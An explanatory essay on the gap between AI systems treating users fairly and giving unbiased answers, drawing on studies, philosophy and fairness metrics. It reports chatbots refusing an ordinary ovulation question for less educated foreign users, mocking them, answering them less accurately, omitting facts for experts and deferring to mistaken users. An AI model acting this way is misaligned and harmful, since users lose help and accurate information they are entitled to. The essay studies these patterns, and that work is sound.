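# Fair treatment of users by AI systems, and how it differs from unbiased output

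## What is the difference between treating users fairly and giving unbiased answers?

An AI system treats users fairly if it helps each of them equally well. Its answers are unbiased if they don't favor one side or group without good reason. A system can meet either standard while failing the other, but much of the writing on AI fairness treats them as the same.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) sent Anthropic's Claude Sonnet two versions of the question "How do I quit smoking?", one from a 16-year-old high school student who had gone from vaping to cigarettes and one from a 40-year-old lung doctor who had smoked in secret for years. The student's answer suggested talking to a trusted adult or the school nurse and left out the prescription drugs that help people stop. The doctor's answer dwelt on the shame that healthcare workers feel about smoking.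 Of the seven basic facts the researchers looked for, such as nicotine replacement, withdrawal symptoms and telephone quit-lines, the student's answer covered three and the doctor's covered two.

Neither answer took sides. The possible fault is that each person learned less than the question called for. There is a medical reason for part of what the student's answer left out, since US guidelines do not recommend prescription cessation drugs for minors, though a chatbot could still name the drugs and explain why they are not the usual choice at 16. That reason does not apply to the pulmonologist, because the clinical guidance is the same for an expert as for anyone else.

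### How the user gets into the answer

Developers train a large language model on large amounts of text, first to continue a passage and then, using feedback, to give answers that people prefer. A chatbot lets people converse with such a model, and an AI agent also lets the model take actions, such as sending an email. In both cases, the model computes its reply from all the text it receives, including anything about the user. The same message can also produce different answers by chance, so one pair of answers proves little on its own. For this reason, Yousefi and colleagues repeated every combination of user and question five times.

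Users often state the relevant facts themselves, as the student and the pulmonologist did, but some services also collect them. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, notes that the chatbot Pi asks every user for a first name, and that ChatGPT's Memory feature can store a name the user has mentioned and carry it into later chats. The name then accompanies questions the user never thought to attach it to. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) imitates this by placing a memory note that gives the user's name as Tyrone before a message about two days of unexplained weight loss. It uses medical cases chosen so that the right advice does not depend on race or gender, so any systematic difference between names would need explaining.

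An assistant can also pick up hints about a user's schooling and first language from their spelling and grammar. If it has access to the user's mailbox or calendar, it can find their employer and home address there, even if no one types them into the chat.

How much models respond to indirect signs of a user's demographics is less clear. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave models a single earlier conversation and then asked for legal, medical or financial advice. The models were poor at inferring the user's demographic traits, and their advice differed minimally between demographic groups. But the earlier conversation did change the advice, often unpredictably, and its topic predicted the change better than the user's demographics did. Because topics partly correlate with demographics, two groups can still get different advice even if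 the model never worked out which user belonged to which group.

### The user and the people an answer is about

Eloundou and colleagues give the example of Lakisha, who is using a chatbot to write a reference letter for Emily, who wants a job at Harvard. Lakisha is the user. Emily is the subject, and her prospects depend partly on a conversation she never sees. *First-person fairness* is fairness toward Lakisha, which means that the chatbot helps her as well as it would help a user with another name. *Third-person fairness* is fairness toward Emily and anyone else a system helps someone make a decision about.

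Most research on algorithmic fairness developed around third-person cases, in which a bank, a court or an employer uses software to rank people. The standard measures were suited to those cases. Statistical parity, for instance, requires a system to give the favourable decision to the same share of each group. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter receives no decision that could be counted, so the measure does not apply.

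Eloundou and colleagues justify their focus on users partly by how people use chatbots. They suggest that individuals may use a chatbot to write their own résumé more than to screen other people's, and OpenAI's rules prohibit the high-stakes automated decisions that are most likely to harm third parties. The point about use is plausible, but the point about rules is weaker because a prohibition is little evidence of what customers actually do.

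An AI system can treat a user fairly and still give that user a biased answer. Suppose a recruiter asks for a ranking of forty applicants and gets quick, clear and thorough help, but the system marks down everyone with a foreign name. The applicants have a serious complaint, even though the recruiter was treated fairly as a user. Because a biased answer often harms people outside the conversation, checking answers for bias is not enough to establish how well a system treats its users.

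### What can differ between users

A working definition of fair treatment is service that differs between users only for reasons relevant to the request and to the user's own interests. This definition allows many differences, and researchers have found differences in several parts of the service.

The plainest way a model can treat users unfairly is to answer some of them less accurately than others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a short biography of the user. Claude Opus answered 95.6% of science exam questions correctly without a biography, but only 69.3% with a biography of an Iranian user with little schooling.

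Refusals also differed. Claude Opus declined about 11% of the questions that came with biographies of less educated foreign users, against 3.6% with no biography. For example, it declined to tell one such user on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, but answered the same question for the others. GPT-4 refused almost nobody in the same experiments. When the researchers read through the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users and in under 1% for highly educated ones. The models date from 2024, and the researchers acknowledge that their invented biographies verge on caricature, which may have exaggerated the effect.

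Users cannot easily tell what an answer has left out. Yousefi and colleagues tested six models in the spring of 2026, and all six named prescription drugs less often to teenagers than to adults. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the rates were 22% for teenagers and 88% for 40-year-olds. Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer facts than novices. Claude Sonnet gave experts an average of 2.7 facts out of seven and novices 4.2. The expert and novice personas also differed in occupation and smoking history, so the researchers do not attribute the gap to expertise alone. Novices were at a disadvantage in another way, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash referred them to a doctor or another authority in 69% of its answers, compared with 26% for experts.

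Finally, a system can recommend different options to different users. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) collected prompts from survey respondents, obtained a model's advice on each, and simulated the financial results of following it, with the same job losses and market returns for everyone. Prompts from people who had scored poorly on a financial literacy test led to less wealth. The prompts themselves may explain part of this gap, since people who know less about money presumably ask different questions. The paper therefore separates demand (what people ask) from supply (how the model responds to the same or similar prompts when the apparent user changes). Only supply clearly concerns how the system treats people. But one could argue that a good human adviser notices a badly framed question and makes up for it, and that a chatbot that doesn't is still serving some of its users worse.

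Whether a difference matters depends on the harm it does. In her 2017 lecture "The Trouble with Bias", the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford distinguished harms of allocation from harms of representation. Later guides add quality-of-service harms.

An allocation harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity, a resource or information, according to Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the documentation of a free toolkit for measuring fairness. A standard example is a lending system that rejects creditworthy applicants from one group. A representation harm occurs when a system demeans a group or leaves it out. Fairlearn gives the example of a search engine that returns colonial-era sites and omits Great Zimbabwe when asked for historical sites in southern Africa. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some people than for others, as when speech recognition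 transcribes one accent less accurately than another. Microsoft's *Fairness-related harms in AI systems* uses speech recognition and face detection as its examples.

These categories overlap. Poole-Dayan and colleagues class unequal access to reliable information as an allocation harm and the mockery as a representation harm, and both affected the same imagined users. Still, the categories help distinguish fair treatment from unbiased answers. Quality of service is nearly the same as first-person fairness. A representation harm need not involve unequal service, since the search engine that overlooks Great Zimbabwe may overlook it for everybody.

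### Four combinations

Crossing the two standards gives four cases. "Biased" in this table refers to slant in the content of answers.

| | Unbiased output | Biased output |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair treatment of users** | In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, Melissa and Anthony both ask what 44:4 is, and both learn that 44 divided by 4 equals 11. | Every user who asks about a policy gets advice that favours whatever is already in place. |
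| **Unfair treatment of users** | An invented system answers 95% of one group's questions correctly and 85% of another's, and its errors lean in no direction. | Mary and John send the same request for career advice. The chatbot suggests nursing to Mary and medicine to John. |

The Mary and John case, also from Eloundou and colleagues, is what most people have in mind when they worry about AI fairness. It fails both standards because the two users get different service and the difference repeats a stereotype. Cases that fail only one standard need more explanation.

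A recent experiment illustrates how chatbots can treat users equally and still give biased answers. In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026), published in *Environmental Research Communications*, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested whether chatbots prefer existing conditions to change in advice on cars, recipes, home heating and policy. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the design of the policy part, which was the controlled one. In one scenario, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot says no. When the question is reworded so that the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the chatbot says to keep it.

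The study used 24 such scenarios, crossing four topics with three user roles and two phrasings. It tested each one at every trade-off from 1% to 100%, once as a new plan and once as an existing one, for a total of 4,800 prompts per chatbot and 28,800 responses from six chatbots. A separate AI model sorted the responses into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one author checked a sample by hand. The chatbots said to proceed about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new.

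The paper also estimates that the odds of a go-ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The pooled percentages give a ratio of about 4.5, so the larger figure probably comes from comparing each scenario with its reworded version. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering, which suggests that the pattern is common to current models.

A preference for the status quo is sometimes reasonable, because change has downsides and people may have made plans around an existing rule. In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes says the same caution might be very good for things like proven medical advice. But the policy dilemmas keep the stated trade-off the same and vary only which side is already in place, so it is hard to explain a swing from 34% to 70% by the merits of either side. The researchers saw no strong sign of this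 preference in recipes or home heating.

In the policy test, the answer depended on the plan's status, which is a fact about the request. As far as this test shows, two staffers of different race or age who sent the same words would get the same tilt. That is equal treatment in the sense relevant to the table, though the experiment did not set out to compare users by race or age. The car questions fit less neatly, because chatbots recommended electric vehicles more readily to a user from Norway than to one from Canada. That is a difference in how users were treated, whether or not it is justified.

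A slant applied equally to all users can also affect some of them more than others. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions with two opposing answers each, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. It forced each model to pick a side, then measured how far that pick moved the model's other responses. When told to argue for a given side, the models argued either one at close to full strength. When a user facing the decision asked for advice, all six shifted toward their own pick, though by very different amounts. This does little harm to users who already lean the same way as the model, but it steers those who lean the other way, most of whom probably expected something more objective than a friend's opinion.

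The opposite case, unequal treatment without slanted content, is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about how much tax people owe. Group A gets the right figure 95% of the time and group B 85% of the time. When the chatbot is wrong, it is too high as often as it is too low, and by similar amounts. Write $e$ for the chatbot's figure minus the true one. Then the average error is zero for both groups,

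$$E[e \mid A] = E[e \mid B] = 0,$$

while the chance of an error is three times as large for group B:

$$P(e \neq 0 \mid A) = 0.05, \qquad P(e \neq 0 \mid B) = 0.15.$$

Out of a thousand questions from each group, that is 50 wrong answers for A and 150 for B. No answer disparages anyone, and the errors favour neither the taxpayer nor the tax office. But group B still gets worse service, and nothing about its members' tax affairs explains why. A gap like this could arise unintentionally if the training data contained little text written the way group B writes.

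A persistent ten-point gap is itself a bias in the broad sense that some philosophers give the word, a systematic departure from a standard of symmetry. But the asymmetry is between the users who receive the answers, and the answers themselves are symmetrical. An auditor who reads all the tax answers for slant, without knowing who received which, will therefore find none. Resending the turbine question under different names may also show no difference between users, and an auditor who relies on that test will miss the tilt toward existing policy.

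### Why people confuse the two

The main reason is that many definitions describe fairness as the absence of bias. Reference works commonly introduce fairness in machine learning as the effort to correct algorithmic bias. Companies do something similar. In OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), the public summary of the study of user names, first-person fairness becomes "how biases affect users directly". A reader who starts from that phrase will look for stereotypes, and could easily overlook a plain shortfall in service. (The study itself did check the quality of answers as well.)

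Lindloff and Siegert (2025), in *Defining bias in AI-systems*, argue that a model can be free of bias and still treat people unfairly. They call the opposition between "biased" and "fair" a false dichotomy and ask the reader to imagine a model that designs a school curriculum from data on every child in the world. No group is over- or underrepresented, so by the usual account the model is unbiased. But it sets the same lessons at the same pace for every child, including a physically disabled boy in suburban Africa and a selectively mute girl in urban Europe. Lindloff and Siegert assume most people would call that model biased, but they see the real problem as discrimination.

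The conclusion seems right, but the example could support it better. A model with complete data could still adapt the lessons to each child instead of writing a single curriculum. The unfairness comes from the decision to give everyone the same lessons, which being unbiased neither requires nor rules out. Lindloff and Siegert also call justified differences in treatment "good" bias, which leaves "bias" with two meanings.

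Fairlearn's documentation instead defines unfairness by the harm a system does to people, whatever the cause or intent, and avoids the words "bias" and "debiasing" when describing what the software does. By that definition, the tax chatbot is unfair to group B even if nobody intended its errors. Whether the status-quo chatbots are unfair to anyone would depend on whom their caution harms, which the 70% and 34% figures don't show.

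## Does treating users equitably mean treating them all the same?

Treating users equitably doesn't mean treating them all the same, although identical treatment is a reasonable place to start. It can fail some people badly, as the single curriculum that Lindloff and Siegert imagine does. The hard part is deciding which differences between people justify giving them something different.

### Like cases alike

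Most discussions start from Aristotle, who held that like cases should be treated alike. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that people quarrel when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. He says everyone agrees that shares should follow merit of some kind, but they disagree about what counts as merit. For supporters of democracy it is being a free person, for supporters of oligarchy it is wealth or noble birth, and for supporters of aristocracy it is excellence. They can all consistently apply the principle that shares should follow merit and still give the same office to different people.

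Aristotle's rule excludes very little by itself. Gosepath (2014), in *The Principles and the Presumption of Equality*, calls it "quite empty" until someone says which features make two cases equal. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found less accurate answers for a user with little schooling. Anyone who thinks schooling makes two users unlike cases could accept those answers without breaking the rule.

In *Politics*, Aristotle argues that the best flutes should go to the best player, even if another player has a nobler family or a handsomer face, because birth and looks don't improve the music. Which differences between people are relevant therefore depends on what the good is for. People ask a science question to find out the right answer, so their schooling may affect how best to explain it, but not which answer is right.

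The flute example applies only partly to chatbots. Good flutes are scarce, so it makes sense to give them to whoever will play them best. A chatbot that followed the same rule would save its best answers for people who already know a lot. That would be unjustified, because giving one user a good answer doesn't prevent the chatbot from giving good answers to others.

Which differences between people are relevant also depends on the task. Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?*, note that two people may be equals when they buy a croissant and unequal when they pay taxes. The tax office needs to know their incomes, which are irrelevant to the baker.

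### Formal equality and equity

Formal equality here means treating everyone identically, whatever group they belong to. (Philosophers also use the term for Aristotle's formula, which is less strict.) Equity means taking account of people's different circumstances and needs.

Aristotle made a similar distinction between numerical equality, which gives everyone the same amount, and proportional equality, which gives people what they are due. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) explains that giving everyone the same amount is unjust unless people are equal in the relevant respects.

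The entry also discusses the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between treating people as equals, with equal concern and respect, and giving them equal treatment. For example, a teacher might print one pupil's exam in large type because every pupil's chance of doing well matters equally.

Some writers use "equity" more narrowly, to mean correcting the effects of past injustice. Urchs and colleagues describe a lender that adjusts applicants' incomes to remove the effect of the gender pay gap, on the grounds that individuals are not responsible for it. A pupil who can't read small print needs the large-type exam regardless of any past injustice. Most of what a chatbot can do for an individual user is closer to this kind of help than to the lender's adjustment.

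### What a user can claim

John Broome, a philosopher who trained as an economist, gave a more exact account of fairness, based on claims, in his 1990 paper "Fairness". A person has a claim to something when others have a duty to that person to provide it. A good reason to provide it is not enough. Piller points out in *Treating Broome Fairly* that needing an onion for dinner does not usually give someone a claim to one, though it may if a neighbour owes them a favour. Claims can come from needs, rights, debts of gratitude and other sources, and Broome does not offer a complete list.

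Fairness then requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Wintein and Heilmann (2024) illustrate this in *How to be absolutely fair Part I* with a debtor, Romeo, who owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. The claims are equally strong because Romeo owes both debts in the same way, so he should pay half of each, 10 to Abram and 30 to Benvolio.

But paying 5 and 15 would be just as fair on Broome's account, and so would paying nothing, because he treats fairness as purely a comparison between people. He adds a separate requirement that claims be satisfied, which Romeo breaks by keeping the money. Wintein and Heilmann instead hold that a shortfall can be unfair to Abram in itself, whatever Benvolio receives.

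By Broome's definition, a chatbot that refuses every question from everyone is perfectly fair. Wintein and Heilmann disagree, but this matters less than it may seem, because both sides think the chatbot's users have a legitimate complaint. Comparing users with each other is therefore never a complete test of how well a system treats them.

Any duty to users falls most naturally on the company that offers the assistant, since it invites the public to bring questions and often charges for the service. That invitation plausibly entitles every user to an honest and competent attempt at an answer, but not to a welcome result, since the correct answer to a tax question may be that the user owes money.

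Payment can strengthen a user's claim to some things. In an example from Wintein and Heilmann, one partner worked on a project one day a week and the other worked three, so they should split its value of 20 into 5 and 15. A subscriber may likewise have a stronger claim than a free user to scarce computing time. But the free user's claim to a true answer seems no weaker, because the company is asking both to rely on what they read.

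That claim is also more like Abram's debt than like a partner's share. Romeo owes Abram 20 regardless of what he owes anyone else, whereas the partners have to compare their contributions before either knows what to expect. An AI company also rarely lacks the resources to meet every user's claim, since a correct answer to one user takes almost nothing from another. If its servers are overloaded, Broome's theory supports a lottery among users with equal claims, which gives them equal chances even though some still get nothing.

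Broome's theory leaves open what people have claims to. Piller illustrates this with scarce life-saving treatment. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have the stronger claim, but if they only have a claim to medical attention, age makes no difference. A user's claim might be to a correct text or to an answer they can understand, and these two claims can require different treatment.

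### Fairness as a distance between people

Computer scientists have turned Aristotle's formula into an inequality. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, were thinking about systems that sort people, such as one that decides which credit card offer to show a visitor to a website. Their rule, which researchers now call individual fairness, is

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y).$$

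Here $x$ and $y$ are two people, $M$ is the system, and $M(x)$ is the set of probabilities of each possible outcome for person $x$. Using probabilities suits chatbots, whose answers vary by chance. $D$ measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are, and $d$ measures how different the two people are for the task at hand, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1 for a very large one. Under this rule, the treatment of two people may differ by no more than the people differ in ways relevant to the task.

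Suppose a chatbot answers tax questions in either standard or plain wording. A fluent reader gets plain wording 10% of the time and a language learner gets it 70% of the time. One common choice for $D$ adds up the gaps in probability and halves the total:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.90 - 0.30| + |0.10 - 0.70|\right) = 0.6.$$

Whether 0.6 is too much depends entirely on $d$, so the moral disagreement is about what $d$ should be. Someone who thinks only finances matter to a tax question would set $d$ at 0 for two people with the same finances, and the chatbot would fail. Someone who also counts reading level might set $d$ at 0.7, and it would pass.

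Whether a gap is unfair also depends on which outcomes are compared. The earlier tax chatbot was right 95% of the time for one group and 85% for the other, so $D$ is only 0.1. But belonging to a group is no reason to get a wrong figure, so $d$ should be 0 for this purpose. This makes the gap unfair, even though the much larger gap in wording may not be.

Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the choice of $d$ is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organisation could propose it. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions bringing in a human arbiter as another option.

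Deciding which users are similar is harder for a general-purpose chatbot. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) warns that people who are similar in one context may not be similar in another, and a chatbot may go from tax to chest pain to a school essay within a minute. Even for a single task, according to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), the right measure of similarity will often not be a simple function of the data the system has. For example, a chatbot can't tell from a misspelled word alone whether the user is a learner or just in a hurry.

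The rule itself also has a gap, because it limits how differently a system may treat people but never requires any difference, so identical treatment always satisfies it. Dwork and colleagues point this out. They leave the reasons for treating people differently to a separate measure of loss, which the system minimises within the limit. In their examples, the loss largely reflects what a business wants. A chatbot company that cared only about its own costs could therefore send everyone the same text, written for fluent readers, and still satisfy the rule.

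### Equality of what?

The learner who receives that text needs a different kind of argument, which the economist Amartya Sen gave in a Stanford lecture, *Equality of What?* (1979). Sen objected to theories that compare people by the goods they have, chiefly John Rawls's theory of justice, which uses a list of goods such as income and rights. People differ in health, climate, working conditions and body size, so the same goods do not let them do the same things. A disabled person with an average income may still be unable to get around. Sen saw an element of "fetishism" in treating the goods themselves as the advantage.

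Comparing people by their satisfaction has its own problems. If the aim is to maximise total satisfaction, money should go to whoever enjoys it most, so a disabled person who gets less satisfaction from each pound could also end up with less money. If the aim is equal satisfaction, a disabled person who happens to be cheerful has no claim to help. Sen proposed comparing people's basic capabilities instead, such as being able to move about, feed themselves or take part in the life of their community.

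Goods, capabilities and satisfaction all have counterparts in a chatbot conversation. The text of the answer is a good, and being able to act on it is something like a capability. Satisfaction corresponds to user ratings, which are easy to collect but can mislead in the way Sen feared, since a learner may thank the chatbot for an answer they have misunderstood.

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a fluent reader and a language learner have each spent $1,000 on tools for work and ask a chatbot whether they can deduct it from their taxable income. They can. The fluent reader pays tax at 30% and would save $300, while the learner earns less, pays 10% and would save $100. The chatbot's standard answer is correct, but only 60% of learners understand it, compared with 90% of fluent readers. A plainer version raises the learners' figure to 88%. The example assumes that everyone who understands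 the answer claims the deduction and nobody else does.

| What should be equal? | Same text for both | Plainer rewrite for the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Equal | Unequal |
| Accuracy | Equal | Equal, if the rewrite keeps every fact |
| Understanding | 90% and 60% | 90% and 88% |
| Benefit (average tax saved) | $270 and $60 | $270 and $88 |

The standard answer meets the standards of identical text and equal accuracy, even though it leaves four in ten learners without the information they asked for. The rewrite does better on equal understanding. It still falls far short of equal benefit, because almost all of the remaining gap comes from the two tax rates. The chatbot could close that gap only by confusing fluent readers until about 29% of them understood, which would lower their average saving to match the learners' $88.

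Equal benefit is therefore too much to expect of an assistant, at least in this case, because parliament sets the tax rates. Equal understanding is a better target because the chatbot controls its wording, but it also needs a minimum level. A chatbot could equalise understanding by making the answer for fluent readers so obscure that only 60% of them followed it. That would pass Broome's comparison, which is why his separate requirement to satisfy claims matters.

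If fluent readers do just as well with the plain version, the company can give everyone the same text and still achieve nearly equal understanding. The two goals conflict again when the plain version is much longer, or when it drops an exception that a fluent reader wanted to know about.

Sen acknowledged that capabilities cover only part of morality, and that somebody has to decide how much each one counts, which will depend partly on the society. "Understanding" raises the same difficulty on a small scale. A learner who understands everything except the filing deadline may be worse off than one who understands only the deadline and the name of the form.

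### Testing the working definition

The working definition lets service differ between users only for reasons relevant to the request and to the user's own interests. The tax example shows that "service" has to mean what users can get from an answer, not just the text they receive. The standard answer gives everyone the same text but leaves a thirty-point gap in understanding. A rewrite nearly removes that gap, and nothing about the learner's question justifies leaving it.

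The definition needs limits because, taken literally, it would make paid subscriptions unfair, since whether a user has paid has nothing to do with the question. It would also make it unfair to refuse to help a user who has announced a plan to poison a neighbour, since the refusal protects somebody else. The definition therefore works best as a comparison between users with equal claims, and other people's safety has to take priority over it when an answer would endanger them. It also doesn't set a minimum standard, because service can be equally bad for everyone.

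A more basic objection is that people disagree about which differences are relevant, and the powerful usually get to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) describes how the principle of treating like cases alike long coexisted with slavery and the subjection of women, because people thought slaves and women were naturally different from their masters and husbands. Jean-Jacques Rousseau noticed in the 1750s that this reasoning was circular, because people mistook inequalities produced by institutions for natural ones, then used those inequalities to defend the institutions. He later made the same mistake about women, as Mary Wollstonecraft complained in 1792.

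A chatbot could create a similar circle. Suppose it gives teenagers short answers, so they come to expect little and ask few follow-up questions. The company might then read its usage data as evidence that teenagers like short answers. Age would seem like a relevant difference partly because the chatbot's short answers had changed how teenagers used it.

One reply is that the disagreement has limits. Gosepath argues that moral equality rules out treating people differently on the assumption that some are worth less, but allows differences that respect people's equal standing, including differences based on need. The plainer tax answer meets a need, so this view can allow it even though Gosepath lists language, alongside race, gender and religion, as an arbitrary ground for treating people differently. Leaving out the deduction because a learner's tax bill is probably small would be much harder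 to defend.

Another reply is to treat everyone the same unless there is a reason for a difference that the people affected could accept. Philosophers call this the presumption of equality, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to treat people differently. They developed it for dividing up public goods, so applying it to chatbots is an extension. Someone who told a chatbot they were learning English could probably accept shorter sentences for that reason, but few learners would accept it as a reason to leave out the deduction.

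Users rarely know they got a different answer from other users, so they can't ask why. A company would have to publish its rules for adapting answers, much as Dwork and colleagues want measures of similarity to be public. Even then, some cases would remain unresolved, such as how much to tell a 16-year-old smoker about prescription drugs. The presumption determines who has to make the argument, but people can still disagree about whether the argument succeeds.

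The other main objection is practical. Identical treatment is easier to check, because an auditor can compare two answers without deciding which differences between users are relevant. It is also harder to abuse. A company that may adapt its answers can present stereotyping as consideration, for example by simplifying answers for everyone with a foreign name, including lifelong English speakers. Yousefi and colleagues documented facts missing from chatbots' answers to self-described experts, and a company could even describe those omissions as tailoring.

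This objection is strong against guesses based on names. But an easy check is of limited use if it passes the tax answer that only 60% of learners understand. Ignoring differences can also cause mistakes. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority culture that steers its most talented students into engineering, while the majority steers its most talented into finance. An employer that looks for talent among economics graduates and ignores which culture they come from will pick the wrong people from the minority.

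Requiring the same facts for everyone and letting only the wording vary keeps much of the appeal of identical treatment. An auditor could check both versions of the tax answer against one list, covering who qualifies, how to claim and by when, much as Yousefi and colleagues did for smoking. Testing whether readers understood takes more work, but a short quiz would be enough. A company can also limit adaptation to what users have said about themselves, so that someone who writes "I'm learning English" gets plainer wording but nobody gets it just because their surname is Nguyen.

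For a few questions, a rule that every user gets identical text may still be best. If someone asks who can vote and when the polls close, a small change in wording can keep people from voting, and some companies or governments might be tempted to make one. Showing everyone the same official text, with a plain explanation next to it, is safer.

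## How does a fair process differ from a fair outcome?

A fair process is a fair way of reaching an answer or decision, while a fair outcome is a fair result for the people affected. The two often go together, but an impartial process can leave some people much worse off than others, and a biased process can give every group the same results. Anyone checking whether a chatbot treats its users fairly therefore has to decide which to measure, and whether one can substitute for the other.

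### Rawls's three kinds of procedure

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls sorted procedures by how they relate to a fair result. His example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake when equal slices are fair. The person who cuts the cake takes the last slice, so they cut as evenly as they can to avoid ending up with a small one. Rawls calls this perfect because people know beforehand what a fair result is, and the procedure reliably produces it.

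A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict defendants only if they are guilty, but no set of rules can guarantee that. A court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person.

Rawls's example of pure procedural justice is gambling. If people bet voluntarily, on fair terms, and nobody cheats, any resulting distribution of the money is fair. There is no other standard for who should have won. Rawls adds that the bets must actually take place, so nobody can justify a distribution of money by saying that a fair game might have produced it.

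Most chatbot answers resemble the trial, because a correct answer exists but no method of training guarantees that the chatbot will give it. An example is whether a user can deduct $1,000 of tools from their taxable income. Simple arithmetic is closer to the cake if the chatbot passes it to a calculator. Pure procedural justice is rarer. One example is the lottery for computing time that Broome's theory supports when servers are overloaded.

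In *Proceed with Caution* (2021), Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach make a similar point about algorithms that help people make decisions. A coin toss is fair because of how it works, but the fairness of a lending algorithm often depends on how it affects borrowers. Likewise, a chatbot company can't answer a complaint about wrong tax advice just by showing that it sent everyone's questions to the same model.

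### What makes people think a procedure is fair

*Procedural Justice* (1975), by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, reported psychological experiments on what makes people feel that a way of settling disputes is fair. People generally thought it fairer for each side to present its own evidence than for an investigator to gather it, and even those who lost often thought so. Later researchers called the chance to present one's case "voice".

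In 1980, Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules that people use to judge procedures. A procedure should be consistent across people and over time, keep the decision-maker's biases out, use accurate information, allow mistakes to be corrected, take account of everyone affected, and be ethical.

Chatbots offer plenty of voice, since users can explain their situation at whatever length they like. Consistency is harder, because the same question can get different answers by chance. Correctability is also harder than it looks, because when a user objects to an answer, the same model decides whether the objection is right. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) cites research finding that language models tend to agree with users who are mistaken. A confident user may therefore talk a chatbot out of a correct answer, and a hesitant user may accept a wrong answer without objecting.

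Feeling fairly treated is weak evidence of being fairly treated. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that people are more willing to support an unfair outcome if they think the process was fair. The psychologist Tom Tyler and his colleagues found that a chance to give their views is sometimes enough to satisfy people, even when it can't affect the decision. A chatbot that politely invited objections but never changed its answers might therefore get good ratings.

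### Judging a process by its inputs

Computer scientists have tried to measure the fairness of a process directly. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues judge a model by the information it uses. Their measure is the share of people who think that every one of its inputs is fair to use:

$$\text{process fairness}(F) = \frac{\left|\bigcap_{f \in F} U_f\right|}{|U|}.$$

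Here $F$ is the set of inputs, $U$ is everyone surveyed, and $U_f$ is the people who accept input $f$. Suppose nine people out of ten accept the use of a defendant's past offences, six accept age, and five accept both. A model that uses only past offences scores 0.9, and adding age lowers its score to 0.5. One variant of the measure is based on whether people would accept an input if it made predictions more accurate, and another on whether they would accept it even if it made errors more common for one group.

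The researchers tried this on data about COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, and on records of police stops in New York. For each input, they asked 200 American workers on a crowdsourcing site whether it was fair to use. The workers were most willing to accept inputs directly related to the case, such as the current charge. They were less willing to accept juvenile records, and least willing to accept race and sex. Very conservative workers accepted more inputs than very liberal ones.

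The COMPAS data had nine inputs, so the researchers trained a model on each of the 512 possible combinations. Models that used only widely accepted inputs were less accurate, partly because they excluded age, which predicts reoffending well but which many people thought unfair to use. These models also had similar error rates for white and non-white defendants. The researchers explain that the accepted inputs happened to correlate only weakly with race, and warn that this may not hold elsewhere.

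Adding an input can never raise a model's score on the measure, and a model that uses no information gets a perfect score even though it is useless to everyone.

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues surveyed 576 people about ten kinds of information that COMPAS uses, and most respondents thought half of these inputs were unfair to use in bail decisions. In a pilot survey, people cited relevance as a reason in 74% of their responses, far more often than anything to do with discrimination. People disagreed mainly about facts, such as whether a given input causes crime, and much less about how fair the input would be to use if it did. Better data could settle some of those disagreements. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cautions that a measure built on people's opinions can also bring in their prejudices.

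A similar survey could ask chatbot users which facts about them should affect an answer. Many would probably accept that a 16-year-old's age matters to advice about quitting smoking, and few would accept that a surname does. Acting on the results would be harder than with COMPAS, because a developer can delete the age column from a table of defendants, but signs of a chatbot user's background may appear throughout their writing.

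### Similar cases, similar reasoning

A list of inputs also doesn't reveal what a model does with them. It may receive a person's race and ignore it, or never receive it and still penalise people for living in a mostly Black neighbourhood. Wang and colleagues therefore require similar people to get similar decision logic:

$$d_\Phi\big(\Phi(x_i), \Phi(x_j)\big) \approx 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad d_x(x_i, x_j) \approx 0.$$

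$\Phi(x)$ describes how the model reached its decision about person $x$. The distance $d_\Phi$ measures how far apart two such descriptions are, and $d_x$ measures how different the two people are. For fairness between groups, $x_i$ comes from one group and $x_j$ from the other. The rule from Dwork and colleagues in the previous section has the same structure, but it compares people's outcomes.

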